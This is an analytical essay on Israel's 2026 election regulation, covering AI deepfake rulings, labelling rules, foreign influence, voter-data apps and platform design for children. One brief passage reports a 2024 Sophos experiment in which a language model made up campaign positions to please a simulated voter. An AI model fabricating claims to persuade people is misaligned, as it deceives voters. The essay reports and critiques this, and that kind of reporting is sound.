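On the day the rules came out, Sohlberg ordered Bezalel Smotrich and his Religious Zionism party to remove an AI-generated video. It showed a figure resembling Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief running for prime minister, shaking hands with the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas. Mansour Abbas, an Arab member of the Knesset, then joined them. A caption said the video had been edited with AI.

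Israel National News reported that Sohlberg found a breach of Section 13 because the video created the impression of political ties that didn't exist. He rejected the caption as a defence because Facebook's display makes users unlikely to notice it consistently.

Shwartz Altshuler's ban would have produced the same result with less argument, because the video was an AI depiction of a rival. The ruling also brought the law closer to her position by showing that a label doesn't automatically make a fake lawful. But it didn't settle the hardest case, a fake with a prominent label. If Smotrich had put a notice in 96-pixel letters across the whole video, the label would have been hard to miss. Sohlberg's remark in the Bennett case suggests that the video might have been allowed, although Shwartz Altshuler's ban would still have prohibited it.

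In the next case, Likud petitioned against a video Eisenkot had posted on 10 July. It showed him walking through changing scenes, most of them AI-generated, of soldiers fighting, saluting and knocking on a door to bring a family bad news. In the Central Elections Committee's *תב"כ 87/26* (2026), decided on 6 August, Sohlberg ordered Eisenkot to take the video down and pay 5,000 shekels in costs.

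The case depended on Section 2A of the Election Propaganda Law, which forbids campaigns to use public assets, including intangible ones. Sohlberg counted army uniforms among these. Eisenkot's side argued that AI images give nobody an unfair advantage, because every candidate can make them. Sohlberg answered that, besides protecting equality, the section keeps public assets out of party politics and protects the public's trust that the army is apolitical. He reasoned that a campaign that dressed actors as soldiers would be using the same asset, so generating the soldiers with software made no difference.

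Her ban would not have covered this video, because Eisenkot was promoting himself and depicted no rival. The video still broke a provision that is not specific to AI. A label would not have helped him, because that provision applies even when nobody is deceived.

### Free speech and satire

Sohlberg was uneasy about part of his reasoning in the soldiers case. The army is central to Israeli politics, and pictures help candidates argue about it, so limiting pictures can also limit the argument. He gave three answers: the Knesset had restricted the use of the army in campaigns, candidates had other ways to make their point, and the concern might carry more weight in a less clear-cut case. The second answer is the weakest, because a candidate can nearly always say the same thing less vividly.

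The objection is stronger against a complete ban on AI depictions of rivals. Such a ban would stop a party from publishing an AI cartoon of a rival finance minister pouring money down a drain, even though the cartoon would deceive no one and an illustrator could lawfully draw the same scene by hand. In October 2024, an American federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued.

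Shwartz Altshuler could reply that her ban covers only election propaganda, so a satirical television programme would normally fall outside it. She could also reply that a simple prohibition is easier to apply in the last days of a campaign than a case-by-case inquiry into what viewers believed. But parties use satire too, and the wording she signed in June would protect it better because it applies only to content that a reasonable person might think is real. That condition would exclude the cartoon but still cover the handshake. If she added it to her ban and dropped the requirement that AI be involved, the ban would be close to Sohlberg's decision in the Bennett case, where he also said that political speech doesn't include a freedom to fabricate reality.

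### Who secured the labelling duty

IDI told its supporters in the summer that it had "secured" the labelling requirement in the proposed law, "based on IDI research". Israel National News credited the Central Elections Committee with initiating the law, and did so again when the requirement took effect.

IDI's own opinion also counts against the claim. When the four signed it in June, the bill already had a labelling clause drafted by someone else, and they criticised the drafting over several pages. They proposed two main changes of wording, "AI system" and "election advertisement", to narrow the duty, and the first didn't make it into the law. The committee's interest also predated IDI's campaign. Justice Isaac Amit, its chair in 2022, had called for rules on deepfakes and networks of fake accounts after that year's election.

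There is also evidence in IDI's favour. Shapira and Lurie had described the dangers in January, in *Safeguarding the Integrity of the 26th Knesset Elections*. Around the same time Eitan Ginzburg, an opposition legislator who sat on the elections committee, persuaded the committee to discuss AI and foreign interference, according to Ynet's *AI disinformation and foreign meddling*. On 11 May he tabled a private bill. Its labelling clause is almost word for word the one IDI proposed six weeks later, and its definition of an AI system is the same.

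The Knesset's text names Ginzburg as the sole initiator and doesn't mention IDI. The institute may have supplied him with the wording, or the four may have borrowed it from him. The first seems more likely, because the institute had been working closely with legislators. The Knesset passed a different bill.

IDI's influence is easier to see in the rules than in the law. The four had recommended that the chair issue guidelines, that a label stay on screen throughout a video, and that separate marks distinguish created from altered content, and all three happened. IDI can fairly say it helped shape the labelling regime, but saying it "secured" the regime would overstate its role.

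### Foreign influence and the monitoring proposal

Disclosure labels depend on campaigns that can be identified and have something to lose. A foreign intelligence service running fake Israeli accounts won't add them. The Israel Democracy Institute described two foreign operations exposed in late 2025. One gathered tens of thousands of followers through fictitious Arab Israeli organisations and AI-generated content, while the other drew in thousands of conservative Jews through fake religious and lifestyle communities.

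Englman found the state slow to prepare for this. The Shin Bet had found and stopped several suspected foreign campaigns during the 2022 election, but as of July 2025 it hadn't begun preparing for the next election. It told him in January 2026 that focused work had started. In 2019 the justice ministry had written principles for dealing with online election interference. About six years later it still hadn't updated them, despite the arrival of generative AI.

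The elections committee told him that its role is reactive. Its chair can order a post removed only after someone petitions, and must first hear the party that benefits from it. The committee can't take the post down itself, so state prosecutors have to approach the platform. Eisenkot's video was online for 27 days before the ruling, 16 of them after Likud had petitioned. At that pace, a ruling on a petition filed in mid-October would have come after the vote on 27 October. Sohlberg could have issued an interim order but declined, partly because Likud had waited 11 days to petition. Ginzburg's bill would have let the chair order an immediate temporary removal in urgent cases and hear the other side within 24 hours.

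IDI has proposed a system that would detect and classify AI-generated content and coordinated influence activity in real time and report them to the enforcement bodies. Unlike labels, such a system could address the danger of many versions of one message, because it could look for accounts acting together even when their texts differ. IDI also says it prompted the committee to set up a team to monitor digital campaigning.

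The proposal is only one sentence long, however, and leaves open who would run the system and how often it might flag real citizens who happen to agree. Detection may also be less reliable than the plan requires. In the June opinion, the Israel Democracy Institute's own researchers wrote that tools for spotting manipulated content have trouble keeping up with the systems that generate it. The plan also faces a legal obstacle, because the attorney general decided in 2019 that law enforcement should generally not police the content of online posts, including their accuracy, and should act only against abuses such as fake accounts. A system that looked for coordinated fake accounts would fit that policy much better than one that searched political posts for signs of AI.

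## Voter data, social media platforms and AI in daily life

A campaign can mislead voters by showing each of them only the message most likely to sway that person, even if nothing in it is fabricated. Labeling deepfakes would not prevent this. Doing it well requires a great deal of information about individual voters, which Israeli parties have.

### How a party builds a voter's profile

Before an election, the state gives the parties the voter register, which contains voters' addresses and identity numbers. The parties must protect voters' privacy and may not copy or transfer the register, according to *Expert*, a Jerusalem Post article about a leak.

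A party then adds any other data it can find. In an opinion that the Israel Democracy Institute published on 4 September 2026, Shwartz Altshuler listed what campaign apps hold: phone numbers, email addresses, social media accounts, political leanings, whether the person voted last time, and the guesses of the activist who made the entry. Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler (2026) explain in *The Algorithmic Campaign* that private companies may hold shopping, credit and browsing histories or location data.

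It is uncertain how far Israeli parties go in using voter data. After the March 2020 election, an advertising man who had worked with Likud said the party could locate voters to within 15 metres and infer who had stayed at home. He later denied that any such tracking existed. When a party knows little about someone, it can use look-alike modelling, which searches large databases for people who resemble its known supporters.

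Campaigns use the profile to predict whether a person will vote and for whom. They sort people into supporters who will vote, supporters who won't, opponents who will, opponents who won't, and the undecided, then try to move people from one group to another. A party gains by getting its supporters to vote, but also by discouraging opponents from voting.

Software can now write the messages too. In 2024, researchers at the security company Sophos gave a language model a campaign's material and a detailed profile of a simulated voter. When the two clashed, the model could make things up. In one case the voter cared about social justice, so the model credited the campaign with a position on it that the campaign didn't hold.

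Parties get the last piece of data on election day, when a member of the polling station's committee reads out a voter's identity number and a party's observer types it into an app. The party then knows who has voted and, by checking the register, who hasn't. The best-known app is Elector. In a 2022 training video, its makers described how the system could choose a script for a phone call within four seconds of an update.

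In February 2020, the newspaper Haaretz revealed that users of Likud's Elector app could easily download the whole voter register. Elector called this a one-off incident, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Likud’s phone leak exposed personal data belonging to every voter in Israel*. The Privacy Protection Authority investigated and found that Elector, Likud and another party, Yisrael Beitenu, had violated the privacy law. The Seventh Eye, a media watchdog, complained that the public debate was almost entirely about the leak and hardly touched on what such apps do when they work properly.

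Shwartz Altshuler told The Jerusalem Post at the time that if parties exploit all this information, the story of a democracy based on free choice is a fiction. That goes too far, since voters who receive a tailored message can still hear from rival parties, journalists and friends, though they can't easily correct for a bias they don't know about.

### Rules for voter data

Ten months after the leak came a model for regulating digital campaigns by Shwartz Altshuler and Lurie (2020), in *Digital Campaign Advertising and the Threat to Elections*. It had an English summary, dated January 2021, and five reforms:

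- to write the purposes of the Election Propaganda Law into the law itself, including the protection of privacy;
- to make everyone who publishes election propaganda online, including outside groups, identify themselves and mark it as propaganda;
- to limit campaigns' use of the register and of sensitive personal data, ban digital fraud and voter suppression, and require an assessment of the risks to privacy;
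- to let the chair of the Central Elections Committee stop propaganda that breaks other statutes, in exceptional cases that severely threaten a free and fair election;
- to regulate more fully how candidates safeguard the data they collect.

Germany's experience suggests that the limit on sensitive data would be hard to make effective. All the parties there used targeted Facebook advertising in 2021, and activists complained that this broke the European ban on using data about political opinions. In the 2025 election the parties estimated people's politics from other data, such as their favourite bands.

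The Knesset has adopted only parts of the model, such as the 2022 definition of an election advertisement and the 2026 labelling duty. In September 2026 Shwartz Altshuler still couldn't say with confidence that Israeli law forbids digital voter suppression, which she and Lurie had wanted to ban almost six years earlier.

General privacy law has changed more. The team that Shwartz Altshuler led in 2018–2019 drafted a new privacy law, but the Knesset kept the 1981 law and passed a large amendment, Amendment 13, which took effect in August 2025. The amendment classes political opinions as especially sensitive, requires many organisations to appoint a privacy officer and lets the Privacy Protection Authority impose heavy fines. It changes enforcement much more than the basic rules. Consent is still the main ground for using personal data, whereas European law lists six possible grounds. Consent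 is an awkward basis for regulating campaigns because they gather and process most of their data without voters' knowledge. A new law would have been a better chance to rethink the reliance on consent.

Aridor Hershkovitz and Shwartz Altshuler wrote their March 2026 paper largely to work out what the amendment means for parties. They made recommendations to the Privacy Protection Authority and the chair of the Central Elections Committee, and added a questionnaire that parties and app operators can use to check themselves. This approach was sensible with an election months away because it didn't depend on new legislation. Like the 2020 model, the paper carries a notice that its views aren't necessarily the institute's.

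The Authority did publish guidance for parties before the election. Like the paper, it covered the privacy law, the limits on using the register, and parties' responsibility for apps and outside suppliers. But the Authority had already investigated Elector and two parties, so it may well have written the guidance even without the paper. Shwartz Altshuler saw the lack of specific rules for data on who has voted as a gap in the guidance.

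### The fight over turnout data

Justice Noam Sohlberg, the committee's chair, filled the gap himself with instructions published on 4 August that banned party representatives from reporting voters' identities through apps (Al-Monitor, 2026). The lawyer Shahar Ben Meir and the Privacy Clinic at Tel Aviv University had filed the petition on the subject, according to the lawyers Ravia and Hammer. Sohlberg reasoned that no law authorises the representatives to take such data out of a polling station and that doing so violates voters' privacy.

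Likud challenged the ban in the High Court of Justice, which sent the question to the full committee. Shwartz Altshuler wrote her September opinion, with help from Nir Yasur, for the members who were about to vote. She argued that they had another reason to keep the ban, because turnout data make it easier to interfere with the election itself.

She conceded that campaigns can send the same messages without the data. But the data let them time a message to arrive just as someone is about to vote, stop spending effort on people who have already voted, and check during the day whether a message has changed anyone's behaviour.

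One of her imagined voters, undecided between two parties, enters a polling station at 18:11. His phone plays a message in which the voice of one party's leader says he has withdrawn and asks for votes for the other party. The real politician denies it at 18:25, after the man has voted. In the Arab town of Tayibe, a voter gets a text telling him to smile because a camera can see which ballot slip he takes. The text is frightening with or without a camera, because the sender knows he is behind the screen.

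In another scenario, a campaign's system experiments on 6,000 lukewarm supporters of the rival bloc in three towns near Tel Aviv. At 17:08 it divides them into four groups of 1,500. One group reads about long queues, another sees a video of trouble outside a polling station, and a third hears a mayor's cloned voice describe a technical fault. The fourth gets no message. By 17:30 the turnout data show that only the video has kept people away, so the campaign drops the other messages and spreads the video.

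The argument that timing poses a danger is convincing, but this experiment probably wouldn't work in 22 minutes. Suppose 5 per cent of each group, or 75 people, would normally vote in that time. If the video cut that to 68, nobody could tell the effect from chance, since two such groups would typically differ by about 12 people. Even a cut to 50 would only just stand out. The messages also spread through neighbourhood WhatsApp groups and local advertising, so people in the fourth group would see some of them. A campaign could learn more over a whole day, or from much larger groups.

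Her evidence that such systems are feasible comes mostly from advertising. She cited a Nespresso campaign that changed its adverts in response to customers' behaviour and reported 38 per cent more sales of coffee machines. The companies have a reason to publish flattering figures, and a result from selling coffee machines may not apply to voting. She gave no example of an Israeli party using turnout data to keep opponents at home, and noted that the apps' own videos emphasise getting supporters out to vote.

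She examined four prohibitions, including Section 13, and doubted that existing law would catch the abuses afterwards. The ban on pressuring voters, for example, lists curses, vows and shunning, but not a manager messaging an employee to ask why he hasn't yet sent a selfie from the polling station. She quoted a Talmudic saying that the hole is the thief, and not the mouse, to argue that it is better to stop the data leaving the polling station than to chase everyone who might misuse them.

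She considered the milder option of allowing the data to be released under guidelines written with the Privacy Protection Authority, but thought there was too little time to draft them properly. She also doubted that anyone could enforce them, since a campaign could influence voters within minutes, before a rival could ask the chair for an order. People who didn't vote as a result could not do so after the election.

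Two days later the committee voted by a large majority to allow the apps. Amit Halevi, a Likud legislator on the committee, told Israel National News (*Drama at Central Elections Committee*, 2026) that democracy means encouraging citizens to vote, and that Sohlberg's intervention after the campaign had begun was unreasonable. His first point is a fair objection to Shwartz Altshuler's position too. In her own scenario, drivers set out to collect 74 supporters who have no car or have needed a lift before. Without turnout data a party can still offer lifts, but will waste many trips.

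The High Court restored the ban on 17 September, unanimously overturning the committee's permission. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Court rules party observers cannot send real-time voter data during elections*, the judges held that party representatives in polling stations perform public functions and have no authority to pass on identifiable data for campaigning. They also found a violation of privacy. These two reasons were essentially Sohlberg's. An earlier opinion by the Israel Democracy Institute had similarly argued that polling committee members may do only what the law expressly permits. The ruling gave Shwartz Altshuler the result she wanted, but probably not because of the additional reason she had given.

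On 22 October, five days before the vote, the court went further and ruled 2–1 that representatives couldn't send their parties even anonymous running totals. Instead, the committee was to publish turnout for each ordinary polling station at least four times during the day. That gives every party the same information, but a campaign could still use it as a crude measure of voter suppression by spreading a rumour around some polling stations and comparing their turnout with that of similar ones nearby.

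### Social media design and children

Platforms also use personal data to hold people's attention, including children's. In 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by 47 American states over the harm its platforms had done to young people. PBS put the payment at $17 billion. Americans under 18 will get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, restrictions at night, no notifications during school hours, hidden like counts and the option of a feed without personalised recommendations.

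Shwartz Altshuler responded on 7 September in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Meta Agreed to Protect America's Children. Who Will Protect Israel’s?* She thought the new features mattered far more than the money. She pointed out that no court had ruled addictive design illegal, and that about $5 billion depended on Meta's competitors making similar changes. But she welcomed the shift from arguing about content to regulating design. In Israel, arguments about content quickly turn to terrorism, incitement and political speech, while endless scrolling and constant alerts get much less attention.

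She said Israeli law should require platforms to assess the risks their products pose to children, make safer settings the default, and show that their protections work in Hebrew and Arabic. The law has no such requirements. She asked the incoming Knesset to take up the subject, but did not say who would enforce these duties or what the penalties would be.

Focusing on design partly answers the objection that regulating social media restricts free expression, because a rule against endless scrolling applies whatever people post. The director of a study for IDI and the Holocaust memorial centre Yad Vashem argued more fully in the legal journal *JUSTICE* that such features belong to the platforms' business model and aren't part of their users' free expression, but allowed that the answer might differ if one sees the features as the platforms' own expression. In 2024 the US Supreme Court indicated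 that a company's choices about what to show in a feed can be protected speech. On that view, late-night alerts are much easier to regulate than recommendation systems.

Design rules can also keep children from getting information they need. Shwartz Altshuler began her article with a child who opens Instagram after a missile siren to find out what happened. A strict night-time block could stop that child from learning whether the danger had passed. She asked Meta to study how its systems work in wartime, but didn't say what should happen to the limits in an emergency. Stronger age checks can also require platforms to collect more personal data.

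The objection that Israel can't enforce its rules on foreign companies is harder to answer. An Israeli class action against Meta over Cambridge Analytica took about eight years and ended with Meta paying about 8.1 million shekels ($2.2 million). The settlement cited the difficulty of proving direct harm to Israelis, according to Ynet's *Meta to pay millions in Israel over Cambridge Analytica data scandal settlement*.

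A more successful class action concerned job adverts that older people never saw. Meta agreed to pay $1 million and make material changes to its advertising system, according to Globes' *Meta to pay $1m to settle job ads discrimination suit*. Israel's Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had joined the case. So Israelis can get Meta to change its products, at least when a public body supports them.

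Shwartz Altshuler thinks that litigation mainly helps those who can afford it. Bank Leumi, a large Israeli bank, was suing Meta over fraudulent adverts that impersonated it, and wanted the court to order changes to Meta's systems. She wrote that children, by contrast, have no legal department. She pointed to Europe, where platforms must manage such risks or face enormous fines. Israel is a far smaller market and has less leverage, but Meta has to build these features for American teenagers anyway, so extending them to Israel should be fairly cheap.

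### Antisemitism as an economic model

Shwartz Altshuler has made a similar argument about antisemitism, that regulators should look past individual posts to the system that rewards them. In a 2025 article in The Forward, *Antisemitism is no longer just an ideology — it’s an economic model*, she gave the example of a student suspended by Temple University in Philadelphia after an antisemitic altercation at a bar. Stew Peters, a Holocaust denier, then interviewed him on a podcast and gave him $100,000 worth of a cryptocurrency that Peters had launched. The student also raised money through a crowdfunding site. She concluded that hatred had become profitable and called for regulating the ways people make money from it and the financial platforms and technology they use.

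She wrote that education "remains necessary" but has to change, so that students learn how antisemitism spreads and earns money online. The subheading above that passage, "regulation, not education", is stronger than her text.

This is one striking case, and the $100,000 was in a new cryptocurrency whose value depends on what buyers will pay. The free expression objection also applies more directly to her proposal than to the rules for children. Someone would have to decide which fundraising is hateful, and she offered no test for doing so. Part of this student's appeal was for legal fees, which people with repellent views may need as much as anyone. Israeli law could do little here, because the podcaster and the student were both in the United States.

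Shwartz Altshuler seems to accept that the important decisions will come from elsewhere, since she said they are being made in Brussels and Washington. Earlier in 2025, she had warned in *Jews are the canary in the AI coalmine* that AI systems can erase the Holocaust from historical accounts and generate hateful images of Jews. An article on the Israel Democracy Institute's website about the same trip to a conference in Helsinki criticised the American government for promising to fight antisemitism while rolling back rules on AI and ending federal work on content moderation.

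### AI managers, smart glasses and chatbots

On 26 November 2026, Shwartz Altshuler discussed AI that people deal with directly at work and at home in a Globes podcast episode, *ה-AI יוצר לנו תאום דיגיטלי. האם הוא ימשיך לעבוד גם כשנעזוב?* (2026) ("AI is creating a digital twin of us. Will it keep working even when we leave?"). The interview covered AI that copies people's patterns of thought, protection for workers managed by machines, and smart glasses that could turn employees into spies. Globes introduced these as open questions and mentioned no proposed rule. The Israel Democracy Institute's *AI & Tech* page credits IDI's op-ed on AI and the labour market, which is about preparing workers for change, to a different researcher, Gilad Be'ery.

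The rights that she and Cahane proposed for people subject to algorithmic decisions would help in some of these cases, such as when software assigns shifts or recommends a dismissal. They fit smart glasses less well, because an employee who agrees to wear a camera can't consent for the colleagues and customers in front of it. A digital twin is a still harder case. An employer may own the emails and reports a person wrote at work, but it isn't obvious that ownership should include the right to keep imitating the person.

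Shwartz Altshuler's Israel Democracy Institute article *ChatGPT Was on My Medical Team*, which appeared on 11 October, describes how she consulted ChatGPT as well as doctors about whether to have an operation. Its assessment differed from that of the doctors who had recommended surgery, so she consulted another doctor before deciding. She compared the process to a marketplace in which each adviser carries a different weight, depending on expertise, familiarity, availability and apparent interests. ChatGPT was available all night and would answer the same question five times without showing impatience.

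Researchers have long known about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should check it. Shwartz Altshuler thinks conversation changes the problem, because a chatbot explains itself and people can argue with it, unlike a warning light in a cockpit. She concludes that people should be aware of how AI shapes the setting in which they decide, advice that would be difficult to turn into a legal rule. Requiring chatbots to identify themselves, as demanded in the 2022 opinion, would have made no difference here because she knew she was talking to a machine. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not have helped either, because she made it herself.
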